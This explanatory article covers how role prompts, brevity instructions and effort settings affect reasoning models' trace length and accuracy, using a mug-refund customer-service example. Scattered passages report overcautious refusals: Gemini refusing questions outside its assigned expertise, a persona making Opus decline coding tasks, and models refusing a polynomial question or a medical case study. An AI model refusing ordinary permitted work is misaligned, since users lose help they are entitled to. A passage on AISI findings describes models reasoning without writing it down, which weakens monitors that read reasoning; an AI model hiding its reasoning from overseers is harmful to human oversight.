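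### Asking the model to reason briefly

A prompt can also ask directly for shorter reasoning, but the results are erratic. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, added one sentence to the system prompt of seven open reasoning models: "Please provide your reasoning as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps." The models then attempted problems from two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and a cleaned version of MBPP. The table gives the changes in trace length and in the percentage of problems solved for five of the models.

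| Model | HumanEval: trace | HumanEval: solved | MBPP: trace | MBPP: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −50.5% | +4.9 points | −48.7% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −30.9% | +3.1 points | −30.5% | +3.7 points |
| Distill-Llama-8B | −15.9% | +2.4 points | −0.2% | −1.9 points |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | −9.8% | +0.6 points | −20.9% | −5.6 points |
| QwQ-32B | −5.4% | 0.0 points | −7.8% | +0.5 points |

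The same sentence halved the length of one model's reasoning and barely affected another's. Distill-Llama-8B's traces were a sixth shorter on one set of exercises and no shorter on the other. Small differences in the number of problems solved mean little, because one HumanEval problem changes the score by 0.6 points.

Some of the gains may come from avoiding repetitive loops rather than from better reasoning. Huang and colleagues capped output at 16,384 tokens, and in their main tests at least 86% of the replies that hit the cap were repeating the same text in a loop. If a request for concise reasoning keeps a model out of a loop, the model could correctly answer a question it would otherwise have failed.

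On mathematics problems that the model had to solve by writing a program, the same sentence shortened Distill-Qwen-7B's traces by 15% but also lowered its accuracy from 63.7% to 55.6%. These problems are closer to the mug refund than most programming exercises are, though the result comes from one small model on one test.

### Comparing traces at the same length

A concise prompt could save tokens by helping the model reach the answer sooner, or by making it stop sooner with a worse answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Carlon and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's answers with and without a concise prompt after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run had already finished, they used its answer. Otherwise they cut it off, closed the trace and took the option the model then gave the highest probability.

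The prompt gave the model a token budget for reasoning, with instructions to use a strategy suited to that budget and to stop reasoning once it had enough evidence. It shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%. The table gives accuracy when the stated budget matched the actual cut-off.

| Cut-off, in tokens | GPQA Diamond: ordinary | GPQA Diamond: concise | MMLU-Pro: ordinary | MMLU-Pro: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
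| 512 | 42.3% | 41.8% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048 | 52.5% | 53.2% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| 8,192 | 59.6% | 60.3% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| 16,384 | 60.6% | 62.0% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Nearly every run in the bottom row had finished, so its results are close to what a user would get with no cut-off. Traces there were about an eighth shorter, with no visible loss of accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, though, the uncertainty range includes a loss of nearly two points.

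The size of the token limit in the prompt had little effect on how much Qwen3-14B wrote on GPQA Diamond. Its median output was about 3,740 tokens with a limit of 512, which it met in only 2% of runs, and about 3,925 tokens with a limit of 16,384. The model evidently responded mainly to the general request for economy.

Carlon and colleagues got better results with a plainer instruction, which told the model to use "a very concise reasoning strategy" and to get to a usable answer quickly. On MMLU-Pro, this cut the median reasoning trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at the 512-token cut-off from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that finished before the cut-off, but unfinished runs also gave better answers. By 2,048 tokens, the advantage had shrunk to one percentage point, which could have been chance. The instruction is therefore useful to a developer who has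 to cut the model off early, and the experiment gives no sign that it lowers accuracy much with a larger token limit.

One control prompt in this experiment contained an arbitrary number and an instruction not to treat it as a token budget. The median trace length fell by 6%, to 1,020 tokens, and accuracy didn't change. A role that shortened traces by a similar amount might therefore have no more effect than any other extra sentence.

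### Effort settings

The effort setting has a much stronger effect than any of these prompts. Carlon and colleagues compared the low, medium and high settings of two gpt-oss models on hard mathematics problems with open-ended answers, using one run per problem.

| Model | Low effort, finished | Medium effort, finished | High effort, cut off where low effort stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.8% | 61.5% | 14.3% |
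| gpt-oss-120b | 61.2% | 70.6% | 19.2% |

Lowering the effort setting from medium to low reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about 14 points and the larger model's by about 9. This is the clearest case of a setting that reduces both reasoning and accuracy, though the setting may change how the model reasons as well as how long. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's traces opened with more digits and operators and fewer phrases that introduce an alternative approach.

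The last column shows why a hard limit on output is a bad substitute for low effort. A high-effort run is usually still exploring when a low-effort run has settled on an answer, so cutting it off then leaves it without an answer ready. On the multiple-choice tests, low or medium effort also beat high effort at the same length by 14.5 to 26.3 points. At a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from the lower-effort runs having finished. High effort could still be more accurate if the researchers let it finish.

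A developer who tests a role without choosing an effort setting gets the provider's default, which can change, as Anthropic's has. A change from medium to low effort could easily obscure the effect of a sentence about customer service.

### Why the shortest trace is often the right one

Several studies have found that a reasoning model's shorter traces are more accurate than its longer ones, which seems to suggest that brevity helps. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times, then scored the answer with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions.

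| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The comparison is between answers to the same question, so the result isn't just due to easy questions getting short traces. But these traces ended without any limit imposed on their length, and a long trace is often a sign that something had gone wrong. Hassid and colleagues counted words that mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct traces contained an average of 95 such words, compared with 352 in its incorrect traces.

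An invented example shows why choosing a short trace differs from forcing one. Suppose that on a certain question a model sees a direct route in 60% of runs and gets the right answer after 4,000 tokens. In the other 40%, it starts badly, turns back several times and finishes after 10,000 tokens, with the right answer half the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

If the developer runs the model 20 times and keeps the shortest trace, the answer will almost certainly be right, because at least one run will have found the direct route. If the developer instead stops every run at 4,000 tokens, runs that start badly can't recover, and accuracy falls to about 60%, apart from lucky guesses. The correlation between short traces and right answers is the same in both cases.

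Harder questions need more reasoning. Hassid and colleagues sorted the questions into three groups by how often each model solved them, and the models wrote up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest group as on the easiest. But the shortest answer isn't always the most accurate. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length, using two very small models and two sets of mathematics problems. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest answer and then declined. On some problems that were too hard for them, the models wrote less than the problem seemed to need.

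Training gives somewhat better evidence that shorter reasoning can be harmless, because the researchers decide what the model learns from. Hassid and colleagues trained one model on the shortest of ten traces for each of 1,000 questions and another on traces picked at random. The first wrote 6% less on the competition problems and scored 57.9%, against 56.3% for the second. Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer shorter answers whether or not they were right. Its correct answers became 10% to 25% shorter and its accuracy held up fairly well. A model can learn to leave out waste in this way, but prompting a model without this training to do the same has uneven results, as Huang and colleagues show.

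### Solving problems without writing anything down

All of this assumes that the model needs its written steps, which is becoming less true of the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee a model are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

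One of those properties is the need to write out reasoning on hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about six minutes. The student's time is a measure of a problem's difficulty.

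The mug refund takes a person a minute or two. A model of this kind can probably get to "$0" without writing any steps. If so, a prompt that removes the working doesn't reduce accuracy on that question. Written steps may still help despite these results, since a model that can solve some problems without them may solve more problems, or harder ones, with them. The theoretical limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass also still applies, so an order with enough dependent steps will exceed it.

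Many support bots run on smaller, cheaper models, which benefit much more from the reasoning trace. Huang and colleagues tested several models with and without the trace, using HumanEval's short programming exercises and LiveCodeBench's 1,055 harder problems.

| Model | HumanEval: trace off | HumanEval: trace on | LiveCodeBench: trace off | LiveCodeBench: trace on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 89.0% | 40.6% | 61.6% |
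| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.3% | 97.0% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.3% | 95.7% | 77.8% | 83.7% |

On the short exercises, the two large models scored about the same with the reasoning trace on or off. On the harder problems, the trace raised the smallest model's score by 21 points and the large models' scores by 4 to 6. These gaps probably understate the value of written reasoning, because the models could still put some working in the reply with the trace off, and between 19% and 31% of their LiveCodeBench replies hit the output cap with it on.

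How much accuracy a model loses with a shorter trace therefore depends on how far the problem is beyond what it can do in a single pass, and that gap shrinks as models get stronger. But as models do more reasoning without writing it down, their traces reveal less about how they reached an answer. AISI is concerned with monitors that read a model's reasoning to catch harmful actions, but a shop has a smaller version of the same problem. If the bot offers a customer $13.50 and the log contains a trace, the developer can see that the model didn't apply the $60 threshold and can add a line about it to the prompt. If the model did the sum without writing it down, the log contains only the wrong number, so the developer can't see which step went wrong.

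## Separating the effect of the role from the effect of length

Suppose a shop gives its bot a customer-service role, and the bot then writes shorter replies and gets more refunds wrong. The errors may have occurred because the shorter replies left out reasoning steps. But the role may also have led the model to refuse some questions or approach others differently, which could lower accuracy even in replies of the usual length. To separate these causes, the developer needs to vary the role and the length independently. Most published tests changed only the role, so they measure its total effect on accuracy but don't identify the cause.

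### Expert and assistant roles

In the broadest of the early tests, Zheng and colleagues gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with no role and with each of 162 roles. The roles ranged from "mother" to "software engineer" and included "AI assistant". No role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone. Most made no measurable difference, and some lowered accuracy.

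Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy significantly, but with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some roles will produce the right answer by luck. Methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing one at random.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, compared answers to individual questions and used problems that need more reasoning. They had a model invent a suitable expert for each question. On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, the role corrected 40 wrong answers (15.75% of the total) and made 35 right answers wrong (13.78%). Some of those answers would probably have changed if the researchers had run the same prompt twice. On coin-flip puzzles, the role corrected 4% of the answers and made 18% wrong. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on seven of twelve sets of questions.

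One result suggests that a role can affect how a model works through a problem. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-4 solved 19.8% of the problems without a role and 92.8% with one. Llama 3 scored about 86% either way. Joining letters needs no expertise, so the role may have led GPT-4 to write the letters out before combining them. Reply lengths could have confirmed this, but the accuracy results don't include them.

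The same explanation might fit *MathChat*, in which adding "You are a helpful assistant" to a plain prompt raised the number of problems GPT-4 solved from 35 to 79 out of 300. In number theory, the number rose from 4 to 17 out of 50. With the program-writing method, the sentence slightly lowered accuracy on the full set of problems and slightly raised it on the 300-problem sample, but both differences could be chance. *MathChat* suggests that the sentence suits a prompt that reads like a conversation better than one that looks like unfinished code. If so, the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 approached the problems, including how much working it wrote. The solution lengths in *MathChat* come from a different prompting method, so they can't show whether the sentence changed the amount of working.

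Newer tests of expert roles have also found little benefit. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* summarises an experiment by the business school's Generative AI Labs with six models and hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Each model answered each question 25 times under every prompt. Expert roles made no difference to accuracy for most models and questions, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. Assigning a role in the wrong field sometimes made a model less accurate than assigning no role, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some questions as outside its assigned expertise.

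Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, which introduced a system called PRISM. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, they found that expert roles improved performance on tasks that depend on alignment (roughly, the training that teaches a model how to respond) and reduced it on tasks that depend on retrieving knowledge. Recalling a fact takes few written steps, so leaving out steps is unlikely to explain that loss.

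### Roles that imply ignorance

If a role could limit what a model knows, the effect should be clearest when the role is a small child. The Wharton summary reports that the prompt "you are a toddler" consistently lowered accuracy, while the effect of a layperson role varied by model. The summary doesn't give the size of either effect.

Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, found that a role alone hardly limited the accuracy of three small reasoning models. They collected 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, the British school-leaving exam, and assigned the models six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher. When the prompt contained only the role, each model's average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its accuracy with no role.

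Other prompts stated the limits explicitly. The table gives accuracy first on questions above the role's level, then on questions within it.

| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84%, 91% | 90%, 93% | 81%, 88% |
| Rules against knowledge beyond the role | 52%, 87% | 65%, 93% | 81%, 89% |
| "Return 'idk'" for questions beyond the role | 37%, 79% | 43%, 92% | 80%, 88% |
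| Rules, plus an opening for the reasoning trace | 50%, 87% | 53%, 87% | 25%, 51% |

For the last row, the researchers wrote the first lines of the trace so that it began with doubt about whether the model could answer questions outside its role. OLMo had not followed the other instructions, but this opening lowered its score by 37 points even on questions that suited its role.

By analogy, the words "customer service agent" alone are unlikely to stop a reasoning model from doing arithmetic. A rule such as "Only answer questions about orders" is riskier because it resembles the prompts in the lower rows.

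Short, wrong answers can mislead a developer about what caused the error. For example, Sarapat and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B to play a kindergarten student and find a factor of a fourth-degree polynomial. With the role alone, the model wrote in its trace that a real child might say "I don't know", then planned to solve the problem in a childlike voice. It chose the right option. With the rules and the prewritten opening, it called the question too hard, did no calculation and gave no valid answer. Brevity didn't cause this error, because the refusal led to both the missing working and the wrong answer.

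### Roles when the reply is a single letter

Another way to isolate the effect of the role is to stop the model from writing out its working. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the role prompt names an expert in the question's subject and tells the model to give only the letter of the answer. The researchers describe the model's answer as the option with the highest probability given the prompt. Any difference in accuracy between the prompts therefore can't come from the length of visible working.

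The table shows their results on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU with 30 subjects.

| Model | No role | English expert role | Subjects improved | Subjects worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 76.7% | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 19 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% | 22 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.9% | 52.4% | 8 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 46.7% | 19 | 8 |

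A role can evidently change accuracy by a point or two without changing the length of the reply. In the Qwen family, larger models gained more. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps when the model has an accurate idea of the expert and what that expert knows. They tested this by giving Qwen3-4B fuller descriptions of the experts in subjects where the short role had lowered accuracy. In anatomy, the loss shrank from 9 points to 4. In human aging, a moderately long description eliminated a 4-point loss, but with a longer one the model again lost 3 points. These changes amount to a few questions per subject, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

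In another control, which is more useful here, they repeated the same role prompt several times in the language that worked best. Qwen3-8B scored 81.9%, five points higher than with a single English role prompt. Choosing the language after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Still, extra input can affect accuracy even when it adds no information about the role, which is another reason to compare a service prompt with neutral text of equal length.

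### Roles on problems with more steps

Roles seem to matter more on harder mathematics, where the model has to write its working. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 roles on GSM8K and MATH-500. The roles included scientific experts, levels of education, character traits and jobs. The researchers also trained copies of a starting model in several ways. The table compares the starting model with two copies trained with rewards for correct final answers.

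| Training | GSM8K, worst to best role | MATH-500, worst to best role |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 81.1% to 84.9% | 28.6% to 46.0% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 84.0% to 87.6% | 34.0% to 49.6% |
| The same rewards, with varied roles in the prompts | 84.9% to 87.0% | 41.0% to 48.6% |

The starting model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 17 points across the 16 roles, but the standard deviation was only 3.8 points around an average of 42.5%. A single very poor role must account for most of that range. The other roles were much closer together, so a typical job role probably makes a much smaller difference than the range suggests.

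Oh and colleagues explain the effect of training with a simple model in which a role changes how often the model uses each style of answer, and each style has its own chance of success. Let *μ* be the chance of a correct answer under a given role before training, and let *K* be a number above 1 that measures how strongly the training favours correct answers. If the training includes the role, the chance afterwards is

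α(μ) = Kμ / (Kμ + 1 − μ).

Suppose that on one question, a brief style succeeds 40% of the time and a worked style 80%. A neutral prompt produces the brief style in 30% of replies and a service role in 70%. The chances of success are then

neutral: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%,
service: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%.

With *K* = 10, training raises these figures to 95.5% and 91.5%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 4, because training makes the model favour the worked style under both prompts.

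This model assumes that a role affects accuracy only through style. If style meant only length, length would account for the whole effect, as the original suspicion about assistant roles requires. But style also includes vocabulary, method and the order of the steps, and the experiment didn't separate them. The results suggest that a language model trained on checkable answers should be less sensitive to its role, especially if that training included varied roles.

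### Which tests say anything about length

| Test | Did the questions need working? | Reply length in the accuracy results |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Some did; many tested recall | Not included |
| Kim and colleagues | Most did | Not included |
| *MathChat* | Yes | Not compared with and without the assistant sentence |
| Wharton | Probably many did | Not in the summary |
| Sarapat and colleagues | Many did | Averages for each model, not for each role |
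| Zhuang and colleagues | Some did, but the reply had no room for it | Fixed at one letter |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Not included |

None of these tests can show how much of a role's effect comes from shorter working. Finding no difference doesn't rule out an effect of length, because a role that gains two points by helping the model recall facts and loses two by shortening its working would look the same as a role that does nothing.

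### Four prompts and some subtraction

A developer can separate the two effects by crossing the role with length. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 90% | 220 tokens |
| Service role | 84% | 90 tokens |
| Service role, told to write its working | 89% | 210 tokens |
| No role, held to 90 tokens | 85% | 90 tokens |

The total effect is the difference that adding the role makes when the developer changes nothing else:

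84 − 90 = −6 points.

The direct effect is what remains when the role is present but the reply is about as long as it was without the role:

89 − 90 = −1 point.

The length-borne effect is the loss from shortening the reply while keeping the role:

84 − 89 = −5 points.

The role's direct effect and its effect through answer length add up to the total effect. On these figures, shorter replies account for five of the six points of lost accuracy, so a developer who got the model to show its working again would recover most of the loss.

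The fourth prompt provides a check. Without a role, shortening the reply changes accuracy by 85 − 90 = −5 points. Adding the role to a short reply changes it by another 84 − 85 = −1 point. Making the two changes in either order gives the same split, so in this example the effect of brevity doesn't depend on the role.

Real results may agree less closely. If the service role with working had scored 87%, the role's direct effect would be −3 points and its effect through length also −3. Without a role, shorter answers would still lower accuracy by 5 points. The developer should then report that length accounts for between three and five of the six points, because the split depends on whether the role or the length changes first.

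The direct effect is also difficult to measure when it is small. Suppose two prompts disagree about whether an answer is right on 10% of the questions. With *n* questions and one run of each, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about

1.96 × √(0.10 / n).

That is 4.4 points for 200 questions and 2 points for 1,000. A total loss of six points would be detectable even with 200 questions, but detecting a direct loss of one point would take about 3,800. Most developers will be able to conclude only that the direct effect is small and possibly zero.

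### What the subtraction can get wrong

The split is only approximate because an instruction changes more than length. "Write your working" makes the reply longer, but it also tells the model to calculate before answering, and it may suggest that mathematics is part of the agent's job. Any of these could improve accuracy.

A fifth prompt, with no role but the same instruction to write the working, helps here. Suppose it scores 92%, two points above the prompt with no role and no instruction. The service role's 89% is then a loss of three points. The earlier estimate of one point was too low because the instruction had hidden part of the role's direct effect. Asking for working in both prompts would therefore remove only three points of the six-point loss.

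Two 90-token replies may also contain different amounts of working, because a model prompted as a service agent uses some of its tokens for polite phrases. The developer should therefore match the prompts on tokens of working as well as total reply length.

Refusals can distort the result much more. The librarian persona, for example, led Opus to decline some coding tasks. Suppose the service role similarly makes the model decline 6% of questions as outside its job and has no effect on the rest. Accuracy falls from 90% to 84.6%, and the average reply gets a little shorter. If adding "write your working" then makes the model attempt every question, accuracy returns to 90%. The subtraction would attribute the entire loss to length, even though the attempted answers had kept all their steps. Counting refusals separately would reveal the mistake.

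If the model is open, the developer can run a stricter test. The developer takes the working the model wrote without a role, places it at the start of the reply under the service role, and lets the model write only the final answer. The working is then identical under both prompts, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the role affects the use of that working. Rodionov and colleagues used a similar method when they had a model finish the same reasoning with and without Shakespeare in the prompt. The test can't detect whether the role affects the model's choice of method, because the copied working already fixes the method.

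### A real case, in which roles lengthened the answers

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* is the closest published example of this kind of analysis. The researchers started from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as data scientist or cardiologist. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same formal constraints, between one and three, to both versions. A program could check each constraint, such as a ban on commas or a requirement of exactly eight sentences. Eight models answered both versions, and one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, also graded the content with a checklist that didn't mention the role.

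The table shows changes in expert depth and completeness on a five-point scale. Completeness measures whether a plan, program or document has all its parts. The last column gives the share of requests in which the model met every constraint.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
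| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89.0% → 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

The roles usually produced deeper and more complete answers, but all eight models followed the constraints less often. Factual correctness, the measure closest to accuracy, was graded unreliably. On a sample of 200 pairs, two grading models rated the answers written with the role as slightly more correct, and two rated them as less correct.

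The roles also made the answers longer, so length might explain the gains in depth and completeness. The researchers checked this in two ways for the Qwen models, whose answers had lengthened most. They compared only those pairs in which the answer with a role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the other. They also fitted a regression to the differences within pairs, which can be written as

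change in score = a + b × (change in log length).

Here *a* estimates the role's effect when both answers are the same length.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

After the regression adjustment for length, 37% of the gain in depth and 30% of the gain in completeness remained. Length may account for the rest, but the researchers measured length and did not control it. In one example, the model refused to write a medical case study when it had no role, but wrote a detailed one when given the role of medical researcher. Its scores for depth and completeness rose from 1 to 5. The longer answer was part of that change, but the role raised the scores by ending the refusal. A regression on length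 does not distinguish this case from one in which a model only added detail.

The third row shows why the researchers call length a mediator. The role itself made the answers longer, and longer answers have more room for invented citations and statistics. A confounder, by contrast, is an outside factor that distorts a comparison. Question difficulty is a typical confounder when comparing long answers with short ones, because harder questions tend to get longer answers and more wrong ones, whatever the prompt. A developer who only adjusted for length would wrongly conclude that roles don't lead to unsupported details. The adjusted figure estimates the role's direct effect, while the unadjusted one describes what happens when someone uses the prompt.

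Length explained almost none of the failure to follow constraints. The researchers pooled about 33,000 checks of individual constraints from all eight models. The odds ratio for the role was 0.124, so the odds of meeting a constraint (the chance of meeting it divided by the chance of failing) were about an eighth as high with a role as without one. If a model meets a constraint 90% of the time without a role, adding the role lowers the odds from 9 to about 1.12, a success rate of 53%.

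When the researchers added answer length to the regression, the odds ratio moved only to 0.127. In the same example, the success rate would still be about 53%. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the change is about 1% of the role's effect. That figure is clearly small but rough, because adding a variable can shift an odds ratio slightly even when the variable accounts for none of the effect.

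One of their examples looks like an exception. A user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and forbade commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. When given the role of an analyst, it added an introduction and usage notes, which broke the rule by including four commas. The role had led the model to explain itself, and the explanation conflicted with the constraint. Two extra sentences without commas would have been harmless, so word count can't predict the failure.

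## Writing and testing a prompt that keeps replies short

A customer rarely wants to read four lines of arithmetic, and the shop doesn't want to pay a refund it doesn't owe. These aims conflict only when the model's working is part of the reply. Most remedies separate the two, so the main choice is where to put the working, given the drawbacks of each option.

### Two prompts for the mug refund

A poor prompt for the mug shop might read:

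> You are a fast, efficient customer-service agent for a mug shop. Be concise. Give the answer first, in under 20 words. Mugs cost $18. Orders get 25% off if the goods the customer keeps total more than $60 at list price.

The policy is all there, and a strong model would probably still get the refund right. But a model without a reasoning trace has to settle on an amount almost as soon as it starts writing, and $13.50 is the easy mistake. A better prompt keeps the policy and changes the rest:

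> You are a customer-service agent for a mug shop. Mugs cost $18. Orders get 25% off if the goods the customer keeps total more than $60 at list price.
>
> For any question about money, first write your working under the heading WORKING: the list price of the goods the customer keeps, whether the discount still applies, what the customer owes, and what they have already paid. Then write the heading REPLY and give the customer the amount and the reason in no more than 40 words. For other questions, leave out the WORKING section and answer under the heading REPLY in one or two sentences.

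The shop's software shows the customer only what follows REPLY. For the returned mug, the reply could be, "I'm afraid no refund is due on this return. The three mugs you're keeping come to $54, which is below the $60 needed for the discount, and you've already paid $54."

Suppose the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The poor prompt and the question total about 75 tokens, and the reply is 10 tokens long. The better prompt and the question total about 150 tokens, and the model writes about 110, of which 45 reach the customer.

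poor: 75 × $0.000001 + 10 × $0.000005 = $0.000125
better: 150 × $0.000001 + 110 × $0.000005 = $0.000700

The better prompt costs over five times as much, but the difference is only 57.5 cents per thousand questions. It pays for itself if it prevents one mistaken refund of $13.50 in about 23,500 questions. In a realistic product, with another 2,000 tokens of shop policies in both prompts, the better one would cost only 27% more.

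### Taking the brevity out of the role

The simplest edit is to delete "fast, efficient" and "Be concise", the words most likely to have shortened the working. For voice agents, OpenAI similarly recommends starting with a minimal prompt, running evaluations, and adding instructions only for behaviours that fail.

Anthropic did this on a large scale with Claude Code, its programming agent. It removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). One old rule limited code comments to "one short line max", which was wrong for complicated code and sometimes contradicted the user's request. Anthropic now instructs the model to match the surrounding code. A shop could similarly replace a fixed word limit with an instruction to fit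 the length of the reply to the question.

A shop with an older or cheaper model may still need firm limits. Anthropic kept the old rules for as long as it did because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments without them. Some models are also wordy by default, so deleting the request for brevity could produce a long reply to a customer who asked only about Sunday opening hours. GPT-5.5 has a separate verbosity setting, and OpenAI suggests that for concise replies, low is often a better starting point than the default, medium. Using this setting moves the request for brevity out of the role, but it needs the same testing.

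### Limiting only what the customer reads

The better prompt limits the reply to 40 words, not the working. Whether a prompt needs to make this distinction depends on the model. A sample voice prompt from OpenAI combines the role of a "friendly, calm and approachable expert customer service assistant" with a length of "2–3 sentences per turn". That limit is riskier for a model without a reasoning trace, which has to fit its arithmetic into those sentences or skip it.

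This approach depends on the model following the format. If the model omits the second heading, the customer sees either the working or nothing, so the software should check for the heading and run the question again when it is missing. The customer also cannot check hidden working, so the sample reply includes the $60 threshold that decides the case as well as the amount.

The order of the answer and the working matters too. Many products have the model fill in a form for other software to read. If the "amount" field comes before the "reason" field, the model has to answer before it has done the sum, even with no word limit. Swapping the fields adds no tokens, and the only drawback is that the amount arrives later, after the working. At 100 tokens per second, the 65 or so extra tokens in the mug refund take well under a second.

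### Room to think between steps

A real support bot usually has to look up the order and the returns policy before it can issue a refund, and reasoning it wrote at the start can't take account of what it finds. In March 2025, Anthropic published a remedy called the "think" tool. Developers give a model tools by describing actions it can request, such as searching orders. The "think" tool has one input, a thought, which the software adds to the log. Willison remarks in *The "think" tool* that it does nothing else. The tool helps because the model writes the thought down before it acts.

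Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a customer service benchmark in which the model talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy document and changes records in a database. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the model had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. On retail tasks, where the policy is easier, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

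The airline result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the tool alone contributed. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a reasoning trace, and both fell well short of 57%. Anthropic didn't report a run with the examples but no tool, so some of the gain may have come from telling the model how to apply the policy. For the mug shop, this suggests naming the steps of a refund calculation, as the better prompt does, rather than just asking the model to think.

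The tool adds tokens to both prompt and output. Anthropic found no improvement when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow. It has since added a note recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature has improved.

For a new product, then, the usual choice is a reasoning trace with an explicitly chosen effort setting. It needs no headings, and a limit on the reply mostly doesn't restrict the trace. But the developer has less control over how much the model writes. If the mug refund question has 95 tokens of input and the model produces a 300-token trace and a 45-token reply, a thousand such questions cost $1.82, compared with 70 cents when the model writes its reasoning under a heading. That is still trivial compared with the cost of one wrong refund, but it adds up for a bot that mostly answers questions about opening hours.

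### Solving first and shortening afterwards

Another approach is to let the model answer at any length, then have the same model or a smaller one rewrite that answer for the customer. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this for voice assistants in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*. Their step-by-step prompt described the model as "a helpful assistant" that reasons before answering. Their concise prompt described it as "a voice assistant" whose responses should be "concise, clear, and listener-friendly" and should avoid equations. They also trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to give short spoken answers directly. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on SciBench, a set of college science problems, with average reply lengths from GSM8K.

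| Method | Model | Words in reply | GSM8K | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Qwen2.5-7B | 154 | 92.7% | 50.7% |
| Concise voice assistant | Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 87.6% | 45.1% |
| Trained to answer briefly | Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 68.7% | 22.0% |
| Solve, then shorten | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 93.2% | 47.4% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o mini | 175 | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| Concise voice assistant | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 87.3% | 34.5% |
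| Solve, then shorten | GPT-4o mini | 44 | 94.8% | 53.3% |

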